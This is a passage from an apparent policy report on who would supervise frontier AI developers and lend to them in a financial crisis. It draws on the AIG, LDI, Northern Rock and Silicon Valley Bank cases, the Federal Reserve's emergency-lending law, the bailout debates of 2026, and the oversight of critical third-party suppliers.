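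AIG's annual reports gave the total value of the swaps it had sold. Examiners from the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) looked at the swaps briefly in July 2007, a week before the investment bank Goldman Sachs first demanded cash, and decided the risk was too small to measure. The agency never took formal enforcement action, according to ProPublica's *Was AIG Watchdog Not Up to the Job*. *US regulation* reports that the agency later blamed the unregulated market in credit derivatives for limiting its oversight. But when a senator said he had assumed that AIG had no such regulator, the agency's acting head, Scott Polakoff, replied "I'm the one" and accepted responsibility, according to LAist.

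The Federal Reserve Bank of New York began to study AIG's funding only in August 2008. AIG's supervisor, the OTS, told New York Fed officials that it was "generally comfortable" with the company's liquidity. Within days Kevin Coffey, an analyst at the New York Fed, disagreed in a memo that listed AIG's swap losses, the contracts that would require more cash after a downgrade, and the company's limited credit lines. The New York Fed, as a prospective lender, had found in weeks problems that the OTS had missed for years, but AIG needed a rescue about a month later.

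On Friday 12 September AIG's executives told the New York Fed that the company might run out of cash within days. AIG had about $9 billion on hand, and its insurance companies held most of the group's other liquid assets. State regulators, whose job was to protect policyholders, restricted transfers from those companies. New York's insurance superintendent helped AIG work on a plan to release some of the money, but it did not lead to a deal.

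Officials spent that weekend mainly trying to save Lehman Brothers, an investment bank, and left AIG to find its own funding. On Monday, with Lehman bankrupt, the banks the Federal Reserve had hoped would lend to AIG decided to protect themselves instead. The next day the Federal Reserve agreed to lend AIG up to $85 billion and took a claim on 79.9 per cent of its shares. Total government assistance eventually reached $182 billion.

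The Congressional Oversight Panel's *The AIG Rescue, Its Impact on Markets, and the Government's Exit Strategy* (2010) criticised officials for presenting the choice as one between a full rescue and collapse. It argued that they had more options earlier, such as organising a private rescue or negotiating discounts with the companies AIG owed. The Treasury replied that the global economy was on the brink of collapse and officials had only hours to decide. Both can be true, since officials were short of time partly because they learned of AIG's problems so late.

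Congress abolished the OTS through the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 and moved oversight of companies that own savings banks to the Federal Reserve. The Act also limited the Federal Reserve's emergency lending to programmes open to many borrowers, so the Fed could not repeat the AIG loan in the same form. But in July 2012, while AIG was still in a government rescue programme, its non-insurance financial business had gone without a consolidated banking regulator for more than two years, according to SIGTARP's *AIG Remains in TARP* (2012).

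### British pension funds, 2022

Many British pension schemes promise their members a fixed income for life. To help meet those promises, they use liability-driven investment (LDI) funds, which borrow money to buy more British government bonds (gilts). Suppose a fund holds £100 million of gilts, half of them bought with borrowed money. If gilts fall by 20 per cent, the fund's holding is worth £80 million and it still owes £50 million. To bring its debt back to half the value of its gilts, it must sell £20 million of them or get more cash from the pension schemes. When many funds sell at once, prices fall further and they all have to sell more.

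In Britain, the Pensions Regulator oversaw the pension schemes and the FCA oversaw investment managers. Most of the LDI funds were legally based in Ireland or Luxembourg, where local authorities supervised them. The Bank of England supervised neither the schemes nor the funds, but it was the only British institution that could buy gilts on a large scale at short notice.

The Bank's Financial Policy Committee had examined borrowing by LDI funds in 2018 and called for closer monitoring. But no authority had made sure the funds could withstand a jump in interest rates as large as the one that followed the government's tax-cutting budget of 23 September 2022.

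Four days after the budget, fund managers warned the Bank that several LDI funds were close to owing more than their assets were worth. The Bank estimated that the funds might have to quickly sell at least £50 billion of long-dated gilts in a market that normally traded about £12 billion a day. Its deputy governor Jon Cunliffe gave both figures to MPs in a letter that October.

On 28 September the Bank announced that it would buy up to £5 billion of long-dated gilts a day for 13 working days, a ceiling of £65 billion. It raised the daily limit in the last week and extended the purchases to inflation-linked gilts, but bought only £19.3 billion in total. The Treasury agreed to cover any loss. The Bank stopped buying on 14 October, as it had promised, and by mid-January 2023 it had sold everything it bought.

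The Bank could act overnight partly because it was buying gilts, not lending to particular funds, so it did not have to judge whether each fund was solvent. It only had to know that the market was breaking down, which it could see for itself. The division between authorities mattered much more before the breakdown, when the Bank could warn that the funds were fragile but could not order an Irish fund to hold more cash.

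Afterwards the Financial Policy Committee recommended that LDI funds be able to survive a rise in gilt yields of around 2.5 percentage points, and in 2024 the Irish and Luxembourg authorities set a minimum of 3 points. The Bank has also created a facility that can lend to pension schemes, insurers and LDI funds when the gilt market is in serious trouble. The Bank still does not supervise the schemes or the LDI funds, so Britain kept supervision and emergency lending separate here while trying to make the arrangement safer.

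### Silicon Valley Bank had one authority for both jobs

Silicon Valley Bank in California collapsed in March 2023 even though the Federal Reserve was both its emergency lender and, alongside a state regulator, its supervisor. This suggests that splitting the two roles was not the main cause of the other failures. The bank had sold bonds at a loss to pay for withdrawals. Customers withdrew $42 billion in one day, about a quarter of its deposits, and asked for another $100 billion the next morning.

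Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved findings from Federal Reserve supervisors when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks, according to a review that the Federal Reserve's vice chair Michael Barr led that spring. But the supervisors underestimated how serious the problems were and did not force the bank to fix them quickly enough. Barr also blamed weaker rules and a change in policy that had made supervisors less assertive.

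Combining the roles did not make emergency lending work smoothly either. In 2022, Silicon Valley Bank did not test its ability to borrow from the Federal Reserve, and it had not arranged enough collateral to raise the cash it needed in time. The supervisor could have insisted that it do both. After the bank failed, the Federal Reserve needed the agreement of the Treasury and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation to protect the uninsured depositors.

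### Was the split or the supervision to blame?

Poor supervision explains much of how the banks and AIG got into trouble. The FSA had the powers it needed to question Northern Rock's funding, and the OTS had examined AIG's swaps. Merging supervision with emergency lending would not by itself have made either agency examine the risks more closely. The Congressional Oversight Panel thought that even a more coherent regulatory system would probably not have prevented the build-up of risk at AIG, but it insisted that the OTS had the power and the duty to stop it.

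Hector Sants, the FSA's chief executive, said that its supervision of Northern Rock had not met an acceptable standard, but that it was "impossible to judge" whether better work would have changed the outcome (Langton, 2008, *FSA moves to enhance supervision in wake of Northern Rock collapse*). Sants had an obvious interest in saying so. Still, although a stricter supervisor might have made the bank hold more cash, it could not have reopened the markets the bank borrowed from.

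Combining the roles has also not always been enough to prevent failures. The Bank of England supervised British banks until 1998, and both BCCI and Barings collapsed under its supervision. The Federal Reserve supervised Citigroup at the parent-company level, and Citigroup needed a government rescue two months after AIG did.

The split did more damage once the trouble had started. At Northern Rock, three authorities had to agree on a loan, its announcement and a guarantee, and they had not settled the guarantee when news of the loan leaked. A single body might have moved faster, but it would still have needed the Treasury's money and a law for handling failed banks. At AIG, a trillion-dollar company, the Federal Reserve had to work out the finances in a few weeks, after AIG's supervisor had offered false reassurance.

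When Bradford & Bingley, another British mortgage lender, got into difficulty in September 2008, the same three authorities dealt with it under largely the same division of roles. The National Audit Office found that they did much better this time because they had been monitoring the company and Parliament had by then given the Treasury power to nationalise a bank or transfer it to another owner. The comparison is imperfect because the authorities had just been through Northern Rock, but it suggests that preparation and legal powers can do much to make up for an untidy division of roles.

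### What carries over to AI developers

AIG is a closer match for an AI developer than Northern Rock. It had no ordinary depositors, but it faced something like a bank run because its contracts let business partners demand more cash as its credit weakened. The hypothetical developer described earlier had the same problem when a supplier asked for a $6 billion deposit. If a developer had several contracts like this, one piece of bad news could set off many demands at once.

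A corporate group can also hold cash that it cannot freely move to the part that needs it. AIG could not freely use its insurance subsidiaries' money, and CoreWeave's lenders have first claim on cash in the subsidiaries they finance. An official who saw only the group's total cash could easily overestimate how long either company had before it ran short. Lenders to a chip-leasing vehicle might likewise prevent its cash from being used to rescue the developer.

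Ordinary bankruptcy might serve an AI developer's customers as poorly as it would have served Northern Rock's savers. A hospital or bank that relies on a model can't wait months for a court to decide who gets paid. Practical details could matter as much as the law, as they did when Northern Rock could not close accounts quickly. If moving a large customer to another model would take 12 weeks, for example, it would be better to know that before a crisis.

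Mayes and Wood warned in their study of Northern Rock that coordination would be much harder for a firm operating across borders. Britain later faced a mild version of that problem with the LDI funds, and would face a worse one with an AI developer that had chips in one country, lenders in another and customers everywhere.

### Where the comparison breaks down

An AI developer has no real equivalent to bank depositors, who can take their money back overnight. Its customers can leave quickly, but it owes most of them no money, so it loses only future revenue when they go. The authorities had four days between realising that Northern Rock needed a loan and the start of the run, while the invented developer had about four months. If that is typical, speed is a weaker reason to put an AI developer's supervisor and lender in one institution, and there is more to gain from telling the right people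 early. But AIG's last week shows that contracts can drain a company's cash much faster than departing customers do.

A bank's failure can also cause panic among savers at other banks, which is partly why the Treasury guaranteed Northern Rock's deposits. An AI developer's failure may not endanger its competitors in the same way. Customers who left would probably go to those competitors, which might welcome them if they had enough compute. The failed developer's suppliers and their lenders could still suffer heavy losses, so the danger to the financial system would come mainly through them.

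AI developers may also have less suitable collateral than financial firms. The Bank of England lent to Northern Rock against its best mortgages, and it bought gilts that had a market price every day. A developer rents many of its chips, and other lenders may already have a claim on them. Its models might be its most valuable property, but they are hard to price, and a safety regulator might object if an emergency lender sold a powerful model to the highest bidder.

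The most basic difference between finance and AI is that finance had institutions for both supervision and emergency lending. AIG had a supervisor, though a bad one, and the Federal Reserve could lend to it. Frontier AI developers appear to have neither a supervisor nor an emergency lender, so separating the two roles would achieve little.

A rescue could also increase a developer's temptation to release a model early for the revenue. Northern Rock kept making its riskiest mortgages while it relied on public money to stay in business. A lender that cared only about repayment would have little reason to object to a rushed release.

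## Who would lend to an AI developer in an emergency, and should that lender supervise it?

No public institution has a duty to lend to a frontier AI developer. The hypothetical developer that lost a neocloud had $18 billion left and was losing $4.4 billion a month, so it would need about $35 billion more to last a year. It could ask a central bank, a government, or the suppliers and shareholders with the most to lose from its failure. The law restricts what central banks and governments can do, and suppliers would want something in return.

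### The Federal Reserve

The Federal Reserve routinely lends to banks. To make emergency loans to other companies it generally has to use section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act, which Congress tightened after the AIG rescue. The main conditions are now:

- At least five members of the Fed's board normally have to agree that circumstances are "unusual and exigent".
- The Treasury secretary has to approve the programme in advance.
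- The programme must be open to a broad group. The Fed's own rules call for at least five eligible borrowers, and the Fed can't design a programme to keep a particular company out of bankruptcy.
- Borrowers must be solvent and unable to get adequate credit from banks.
- The collateral has to be good enough to protect taxpayers from losses.

The Fed's rules treat a company as insolvent if it is in bankruptcy or has generally failed to pay its undisputed debts over the previous 90 days. An AI developer could pass this test more easily than a test that required a precise value for its models. But it would have to apply for an emergency loan early, because a developer that saved cash by not paying its suppliers might disqualify itself.

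The United States has at least five large developers of frontier models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI), so the Fed could write a programme that met the minimum number of eligible borrowers. If only one needed money, though, the programme would look like the rescue of a single company, which the law forbids. Lending would be easiest to justify if investors had stopped funding the whole industry, but it would then be especially hard to tell whether any developer was solvent.

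The Fed has used section 13(3) to support companies outside finance. During the pandemic in 2020, it supported loans to medium-sized businesses and bought the bonds of large ones, mostly those with investment-grade ratings, while the Treasury put up money to absorb losses. The largest loan in the programme for medium-sized businesses was $300 million, which would cover about three days of what Anthropic will owe SpaceXAI at the full contract rate.

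The Fed might do more good by helping a developer's suppliers. In 2009 and 2020 it lent to investors who bought securities backed by car loans and other debts. A similar programme for debt backed by data-centre rent could let a neocloud refinance before it missed a payment, so the developer might never lose access to the machines it rents. But the programme would also help investors who knowingly lent against chips that lose value quickly.

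### The Bank of England and finance ministries

The Bank of England lends to banks and certain other financial firms. In 2020 it also bought short-term debt from companies outside finance, on behalf of the Treasury, which covered any losses. Only companies that made a material contribution to the British economy were eligible, and an American developer with an office in London would struggle to qualify on those terms. The developer would also need dollars for most of its compute bills, and the Bank creates pounds.

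A finance ministry can lend to almost any company if the legislature has given it the money. In 1971 Congress approved loan guarantees for Lockheed, an aircraft maker important to American defence. The US Treasury also controls the Exchange Stabilization Fund, which it used in 2008 to guarantee money market funds. But the Exchange Stabilization Fund's main purpose is to stabilise the dollar's exchange rate, so using it to pay one developer's rent would be very hard to justify. In the European Union, a government would normally need the European Commission's approval to make a rescue loan, and the Commission generally limits these loans to six months.

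Governments can buy shares too. The United States took a 10 per cent stake in the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion in August 2025, according to Avcioglu (2026), *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure*. The government used money that Congress had already approved for chip-making. The same amount would fund the hypothetical developer for about two months.

A loan can't make an insolvent company solvent, but buying enough new shares in it can. Firm B, one of the invented firms used earlier to explain solvency, had assets of $50 billion and debts of $60 billion. If a government lent it $15 billion, its assets would rise to $65 billion and its debts to $75 billion, so it would still be $10 billion short. If the government bought $15 billion of new shares, Firm B's assets would rise to $65 billion while its debts stayed at $60 billion, and it would be solvent again.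 But taxpayers would have paid $15 billion for part of a company worth $5 billion, and most of the benefit would go to its creditors.

A government pays nothing on the day it signs a loan guarantee, which makes guarantees politically attractive. Suppose it guarantees a $35 billion private loan to a developer with a one-in-four chance of default, and the lenders would recover 40 per cent after a default. The expected cost to taxpayers is still $5.25 billion.

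### Why a supplier might pay to save its customer

Suppliers face fewer legal limits and may have a strong reason to help. Suppose a developer's failure would cost a chip company $15 billion in payments on its guarantees, $10 billion on its shares in the developer, and $5 billion in future profit. The developer asks the chip company for an $8 billion loan, which would give it an even chance of surviving.

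The chip company loses $30 billion if it refuses to lend. If it lends, it has a 50 per cent chance of losing $38 billion, which is an expected loss of $19 billion. Lending has the smaller expected loss as long as the developer's chance of survival is above 21 per cent. An outside lender that charged 10 per cent interest and expected to recover nothing after a failure would need the chance of survival to be about 91 per cent to break even.

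Some suppliers could afford such a rescue. The conservative podcast host Daniel Horowitz, writing for The Blaze, notes that Alphabet had $265.1 billion in cash and marketable securities at the end of the third quarter, although its capital spending that quarter exceeded its operating cash flow. Nvidia made a quarterly profit of $65.3 billion, but its guarantees could cost it up to $118 billion before it recovered anything from collateral. A slump could bring many claims on those guarantees at once, just as Nvidia's own sales fell.

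Shareholders with no guarantees to honour have less reason to pay. If Firm B's owners put in the $15 billion, they would own a company worth $5 billion after its debts. They would do better to keep their money, unless they believed the models were worth much more than the accounts showed.

Several suppliers can also fail to organise a rescue that would benefit all of them. If a failure would cost three suppliers $10 billion each, and a rescue would cost $12 billion, they would together save $18 billion by sharing the cost of the rescue. But none of them would pay for it alone, and each might wait for the others. A public authority can sometimes solve this without lending. In 1998 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York brought together the creditors of Long-Term Capital Management, a failing hedge fund, and 14 of them put in about $3.6 billion.

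A supplier's terms might still harm the public. FTC staff found exclusivity, board seats and consultation rights in partnerships that cloud companies had made in good times, and a developer with four months of cash would have far less bargaining power. A cloud company might require the developer to use only its chips, which would leave the developer even more dependent the next time supplies ran short. The cloud company might take control of a competitor that regulators wanted to keep independent. Or it might insist that the developer release a new model early, because paying customers would help repay the loan and use more of its cloud services.

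It is uncertain how a supplier would treat a developer in an emergency. Amazon, Google and Microsoft resell Anthropic's models, so they could lose customers and be embarrassed if it released a dangerous one. A supplier might also restrain a developer's spending better than investors who were hoping for a boom. But a supplier that competes with the developer could instead let it fail, hire its researchers and take over its data centres. It would have to weigh those gains against its losses on shares and guarantees.

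### What economic theory says about the choice of lender

Economists have studied how to divide emergency lending between public agencies with different interests. *Who Should Act as Lender of Last Resort?* (Repullo, 1999) compares a central bank with a deposit insurer, the agency that repays savers when a bank fails. In its model, the central bank should lend when a bank's shortage of cash is small, and the deposit insurer should lend when it is large.

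The reasoning is easier to follow with invented numbers in a much simpler version:

1. A bank owes its insured depositors $100. If it closes today, its assets will fetch $80. If it stays open, it will be worth either $150 or nothing.
2. The bank's failure, now or later, costs the rest of the economy $30. Each agency takes $10 of that into account.
3. The central bank considers lending $10. If it refuses, the bank closes and the central bank bears its $10 of the damage. If it lends and the bank fails anyway, it loses $20. It will therefore lend if the bank has a better than even chance of survival.
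4. If the bank needs $50, the central bank could lose $60, so it wants a survival chance above 83 per cent.
5. The deposit insurer loses $30 if the bank closes today: $20 on the deposits and $10 of the wider damage. If the bank fails later, it loses $110 however much it lent, because it has to repay any depositors who are still there. It will lend if the chance of survival is above 73 per cent.
6. For society as a whole, keeping the bank open is worthwhile if its chance of survival is above 44 per cent.

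| Loan needed | Central bank's minimum chance of survival | Deposit insurer's minimum | Best minimum for society |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 50% | 73% | 44% |
| $50 | 83% | 73% | 44% |

The central bank comes closer than the insurer to the best decision on the small loan, but the insurer comes closer on the large one. The central bank would be too generous with a very small loan because it would risk almost nothing.

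A frontier developer has no deposit insurer. The closest equivalent is a guarantor such as Broadcom, which would owe money after a default whether or not it had tried to prevent one. Like a deposit insurer, it has a reason to make a large loan that a central bank would refuse. But a guarantor is a private company and would ignore damage to others. The model also assumes that the central bank and the deposit insurer both supervise the bank and can judge its chance of survival. No authority has that information about a developer.

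If loans were divided between the lenders by size, a developer that lost $4.4 billion a month could ask for one month's money at a time to stay with whichever lender was more generous with small loans. The banking model also treats a bank's survival as good for society if the bank is valuable enough. But a developer might survive by selling access to a dangerous AI model, and neither agency's calculation includes that harm.

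### When a supervisor waits too long

*Allocating bank regulatory powers* (2001; later version 2005), by the economists Charles Kahn and João Santos, finds that a single regulator may show too much forbearance, which means allowing a failing firm to continue when it should close. It also finds that banks would be monitored too little under a single regulator. Both findings are reasons not to give one agency every role.

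The first remedy requires officials to set the interest rate on emergency loans in advance. One agency does all the emergency lending. The deposit insurer can close the bank and also insures the emergency loans, so it has a strong reason to act early.

Suppose a bank owes insured depositors $100 and its assets are worth $90. Closing it now costs the insurer $10. If it stays open, its assets have a three-in-four chance of rising to $100 and a one-in-four chance of falling to $40. On average they would be worth $85, so closing it is better. The central bank has offered to lend the bank $40 to pay depositors who want to leave.

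If that loan is uninsured, the remaining depositors and the central bank share the loss after a collapse. The depositors are owed $60 and recover $24, so the insurer pays the remaining $36. With a one-in-four chance of collapse, waiting costs the insurer an expected $9, less than the $10 it would lose by closing the bank today, so it waits. If the loan is insured, the insurer must also cover the central bank's $24 loss. This raises the expected cost of waiting to $15, so the insurer closes the bank.

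When officials can't set the rate in advance, Kahn and Santos suggest that both agencies should be able to lend. They want these loans to be uninsured, because a lender with its own money at risk is less tempted to lend too much. They accept that this makes the insurer somewhat more likely to wait.

The idea of setting the rate in advance goes back at least to Walter Bagehot, who wrote in 1873 that central banks should lend in a panic "at a very high rate of interest", which Repullo quotes in a later paper. A high rate would do less to discipline an AI developer. At 10 per cent, interest on $35 billion would add roughly $290 million to the $4.4 billion that the hypothetical developer loses each month, so its managers would worry much more about whether they could get the loan than about the rate.

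The danger of forbearance would be greater for a developer because its supervisor might also be responsible for safety. Suppose an agency has lent a developer $20 billion, and its inspectors find a serious flaw in a model that brings in half the developer's revenue. If the agency withdraws the model, it may have to report a huge loss on the loan, so it could persuade itself that the flaw needs more study. A separate safety regulator wouldn't have that reason to delay, though ministers who had approved the loan might still press it to.

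Separating lending from supervision also has a drawback. Kahn and Santos show that regulators may have an incentive not to share what they learn. A safety regulator might not tell a lender about a flaw if it expected the lender to withdraw and feared being blamed for the developer's collapse. Separate agencies can also mislead each other unintentionally. AIG's supervisor reassured the New York Fed largely because it had misjudged the risk itself, and a duty to share information would not have corrected that mistake.

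### Does the lender need to be the supervisor?

The best-known evidence for combining the two roles concerns economic forecasting. In *Is Bank Supervision Central to Central Banking?* (1999), Peek, Rosengren and Tootell used the confidential ratings that American supervisors give to banks to measure how many banks were in serious trouble. They found that this information improved forecasts of inflation and unemployment, including those by the Fed's own staff. Supervision therefore seemed to give the central bank information that wasn't in the public data.

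Confidential information about AI developers might also help a central bank. Townhall's *Adam Schiff Just Sent AI Companies a Pretty Harsh Message* (2026) puts AI investment at almost $1 trillion this year, so early news of cancelled data centres could improve a forecast of growth. But the evidence from banking doesn't transfer easily, because the researchers had ratings for thousands of banks over many years, whereas there are only a few frontier developers, with short histories. A central bank that knew one developer was in trouble could not tell from past data what that usually meant for unemployment.

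The study is also stronger evidence for access to information than for control over supervision, because a central bank could get the same data from another agency. That agency would have to share all of it promptly, and Kahn and Santos give a reason to doubt that it would.

The case for making a central bank the supervisor of AI developers is weak in both theory and law. The Fed could not make a loan designed to save one developer from bankruptcy, even if Fed staff had supervised that developer for years. Any lender should still know in advance which chips the developer owns, which assets other lenders already have claims on, and what payments fall due. It can learn this without the power to approve models, and there is good reason to keep that power with officials who would not be blamed for a bad loan.

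### The dispute over bailouts

OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, brought the question of a rescue into public debate in November 2025, when she spoke at a Wall Street Journal event of a federal "backstop" for financing the company's data centres. She soon wrote that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it did not want government guarantees for data centres. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, ruled out a bailout.

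Later that month Senator Warren wrote to Sacks with concerns that the administration's ties to AI executives would lead it to "bail out AI executives and shareholders while leaving taxpayers to foot the bill". Common Dreams' *Ocasio-Cortez Says ‘We Should Not Be Entertaining a Bailout’ of AI Industry* quotes the letter and reports that OpenAI had discussed federal loan guarantees for chip factories. Guarantees for factories that supply many companies differ from a promise to rescue OpenAI, but OpenAI would have benefited from both.

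Part of the dispute is over what counts as a bailout. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that the government has already started one. Its *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* defines a bailout as support to prevent the collapse of a company or industry, then lists tax credits, government purchases of AI and help with exports. Much of this is ordinary industrial policy. It would meet that definition only if the companies would otherwise fail, and no frontier developer is known to be close to collapse.

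In *How Congress’s Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer use law professor Cheryl Block's distinction between overt bailouts, which provide cash or guarantees, and covert ones, which help struggling businesses through looser rules, tax relief or protection from competitors. Their example of a covert bailout is a White House request on 12 November 2026 that agencies limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents. If the request succeeded, it could save a developer money after a harmful incident without appearing in any budget, and could also reduce the developer's incentive to prevent one.

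### Public ownership

In 2026 politicians and companies also proposed giving the public shares in AI developers. OpenAI suggested in talks with the Trump administration that it and its main competitors each hand over 5 per cent of their shares. A 5 per cent stake in OpenAI would have been worth about $42.6 billion. The talks were at an early stage and a deal might have needed an act of Congress, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026).

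Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would give the public a 50 per cent stake in companies with at least $200 million in annual AI sales, through a one-time tax paid in shares. A public fund would hold the shares and use their votes to block decisions that hurt Americans, AP's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI* (2026) reports. By comparison, Norway's sovereign wealth fund owns no more than 10 per cent of any listed company, according to TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants*.

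Neither proposal would rescue a developer, because the government would receive existing value without putting cash into the company. But either could make a later rescue more tempting. Townhall's *Democrats Accidentally Made the Case for Capitalism on AI Bailouts* (2026) asks whether the government would really let a business fail while owning part of it.

Sanders said the public would not lose money even if the bubble burst, which is true in the sense that it would not have bought the shares. However, he estimates the fund's value at $7 trillion and wants it to pay out 5 per cent a year, or $350 billion. If AI shares fell by half, so would the payments, and millions of people would have a reason to want the government to support the share price. The officials voting the fund's shares would also have to choose between delaying a dangerous model and protecting those payments. A supervisor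 that has lent money to the firm it oversees faces a similar conflict.

### The resolutions against a rescue

House progressives have tried to rule out any rescue through a resolution led by Representatives Greg Casar and Maxine Waters. It became public on 28 October 2026, and Casar and Waters introduced it the next day with 11 other Democrats. The draft text (US House of Representatives, 2026) opposes emergency loans under section 13(3), use of the Exchange Stabilization Fund, debt guarantees and share purchases. It says that insolvent AI firms should go through ordinary bankruptcy, and that executives who broke the law or took excessive risks should give up their gains, including any "survival bunkers".

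The resolution's operative clauses on rescues mostly concern insolvent firms, which section 13(3) already bars the Fed from lending to. They cover in much less detail a solvent developer that has run short of cash, the usual candidate for last-resort lending. They go further than existing law in opposing special help for financial firms exposed to AI. That objection might apply to a Fed programme for data-centre debt if the programme kept insolvent lenders in business.

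The resolution could also cause problems for customers. It calls for bankruptcies that support workers and consumers, but opposes federal help meant to sustain an insolvent firm's operations. If a hospital needed a bankrupt developer's model for another three months, somebody would have to pay for the compute. A short-term public loan for that purpose might protect consumers but still conflict with the resolution.

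The measure is nonbinding. Casar wanted a vote on it early in the next Congress if Democrats won power, according to Common Dreams' *We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself*. Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 House seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Senator Schiff then planned a similar Senate resolution for after the Thanksgiving recess. Semafor saw his plan as a sign that Democrats expect the message to appeal to voters, according to Political Wire's *Adam Schiff Plans No-AI-Bailouts Resolution* (2026).

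A statute would have more effect. The *No Bailout for Crypto Act*, a Senate bill, would deny cryptocurrency firms emergency loans from the Fed and stop the Treasury from using the Exchange Stabilization Fund to help them. It would not change the Fed's ordinary lending to banks. Congress could write a similar law for AI developers but would have to decide whether Google and Amazon counted as AI developers.

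Opposition to bailouts extends beyond the left. Horowitz accuses Republicans of reviving "too big to fail" in the name of competition with China, and points out that President Trump has suggested a government stake in Nvidia. He argues that each commitment the government makes now will make it harder to let investors take their losses later.

### Would naming a lender encourage risk?

A developer can benefit when lenders expect the government to rescue it, even if the rescue never comes. Suppose a developer has borrowed $30 billion, and lenders think it has a 10 per cent chance of defaulting each year and that they would lose 60 per cent of their money if it did. They need to charge about $1.8 billion a year to cover the expected loss. If they come to believe, without any promise from the government, that it would step in half the time, they need to charge only half as much. The developer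 then saves about $900 million a year and can borrow more.

Naming a lender of last resort could strengthen that belief. So could naming a financial supervisor, because investors might assume that officials who had watched a developer for years would be embarrassed to let it fail. Some lenders might then stop checking the developer's finances themselves. This is a serious argument against giving developers a special status like that of large banks.

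But investors can expect a rescue even without an official lender. The US government rescued General Motors and Chrysler, although neither had a prudential supervisor or a lender of last resort. Leicht, in *How To Grow Too Big To Fail*, argues that OpenAI gained more from an unspoken prospect of rescue than it could have by asking for one. The impression that it was too important to fail could reassure investors and discourage politicians from withdrawing their support. Friar's remark undermined that impression by forcing the White House to rule out a rescue.

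Leicht doubts that a bailout would come, because OpenAI employs few people compared with a car maker, other companies could reuse its data centres, and AI is unpopular with voters. He wrote this in late 2025, before much of the recent borrowing. His point about reuse is less reassuring for chips that lose value quickly. But many politicians now compete to oppose a rescue, which supports his point about unpopularity.

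Bond prices roughly show what investors believe. Lenders confident of a rescue would hardly have demanded 18 per cent from CoreWeave in November, which is good evidence that they didn't expect the government to save every neocloud. It is weaker evidence about OpenAI or Anthropic, whose failure would attract far more attention.

Officials could reduce moral hazard by publishing harsh terms before anyone needed a loan. Shareholders could lose their stakes first, executives could forfeit their bonuses, and the lender could charge a high rate and refuse any developer that had ignored its supervisor. Investors would then know that a loan would protect the service, not their shares. But officials might soften the terms in a crisis, and investors would anticipate that too.

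A promise never to lend would also be hard to keep in a crisis. The US House of Representatives rejected the bank rescue on 29 September 2008, share prices plunged, and the House approved a revised version four days later. Congress would find it easier to refuse an AI developer if the hospitals and banks that used its models could switch to another developer's before it ran out of money.

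## Can a regulator oversee the outside suppliers directly?

Financial regulators already have ways to oversee the companies that banks depend on, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft. They can require a bank to put certain terms in its contracts with suppliers. In Britain and the EU, they can also oversee a supplier directly once a public authority has designated it critical. A government could adapt either method for the suppliers of AI developers, or pass a law that gives compute providers duties of their own, such as checking who their customers are.

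### Terms in the developer's contracts

The EU's DORA requires banks to include certain terms in their contracts with technology suppliers. If the service supports an important function, the bank and its supervisor must have the right to inspect the supplier. The supplier must keep providing the service for a transition period if the bank leaves, and the bank must be able to recover its data if the supplier becomes insolvent. In September 2026 the European Banking Authority issued guidelines that require similar terms for non-IT services, according to Mondaq's *Beyond Outsourcing*.

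An AI regulator could use the same method without any legal power over suppliers, because the duty would fall on the developer. The developer's contract with a neocloud might require that:

- the neocloud tells the developer and its regulator within a day if it misses a loan payment;
- the regulator can inspect the data centre and the neocloud's cash forecasts;
- the neocloud keeps the machines running for six months after either side ends the contract;
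- lenders who take over the chips honour the contract for as long as the developer pays.

The lenders themselves would have to agree to the last term. Office tenants often get a similar promise from their landlord's bank, called a non-disturbance agreement. Such a promise could be valuable to the hypothetical developer that lost 30 per cent of its compute. Six more months of service would have saved it $8.4 billion, because replacing the compute cost an extra $900 million a month and the disruption cost $500 million a month in revenue.

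Contracts are least reliable when a supplier is bankrupt. An American neocloud in bankruptcy could generally ask the court to let it drop an unprofitable contract, which would leave the developer with a claim for damages but no machines to use. A right to end a contract is also of little use if every other provider has sold out. Anthropic's contract with Fluidstack would not bind TeraWulf, which owns one of the sites, unless Fluidstack obtained the same promises from TeraWulf.

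### Designating suppliers as critical

Britain and the EU individually designate important suppliers to the financial sector. The United States does not, but an older law lets bank examiners review a bank's work at whichever company performs it.

| | Britain | EU | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, as amended in 2023 | DORA, in force for firms since January 2025 | Bank Service Company Act of 1962 |
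| Who chooses the suppliers | The Treasury | The three European financial supervisory authorities | Bank examiners decide whom to visit |
| Test | A failure or disruption could threaten the stability of the financial system, or confidence in it | Effect of a failure, importance of the customers, their reliance on the supplier, difficulty of replacing it | The company performs certain services for a bank |
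| Strongest sanction | A ban on serving financial firms | Daily penalties for obstructing oversight; orders to banks to stop using the supplier | Unclear for an independent cloud company |
| Main cloud companies covered in late 2026 | Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle | The same four, plus IBM, SAP and others | No published list |

In Britain, the Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) and the FCA normally recommend a supplier to the Treasury for designation. They consider how many financial firms use it, how much those firms' essential services depend on it, and whether another company could take over. The Treasury then gives the supplier about three months to respond. The whole process usually takes around six months, according to HM Treasury's *Critical Third Parties Approach to Designation* (2024). The hypothetical developer had enough money for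 only 4.1 months, so designation would help only if it happened well before the trouble started.

The first four designations, all of cloud companies, took effect on 13 July 2026. On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). None of the nine is a neocloud or a specialist AI developer.

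A designated supplier must assess its own compliance within three months and then every year. It has to identify the people, technology and other companies that each important service relies on, test whether the service would survive a severe disruption, and report incidents. It must also rehearse its incident response with some of its financial customers within a year and every two years after that. The regulators review each supplier every year and write to it about what needs fixing, according to the Bank of England, PRA and FCA's *The Regulators’ approach to the oversight of critical third parties* (2024).

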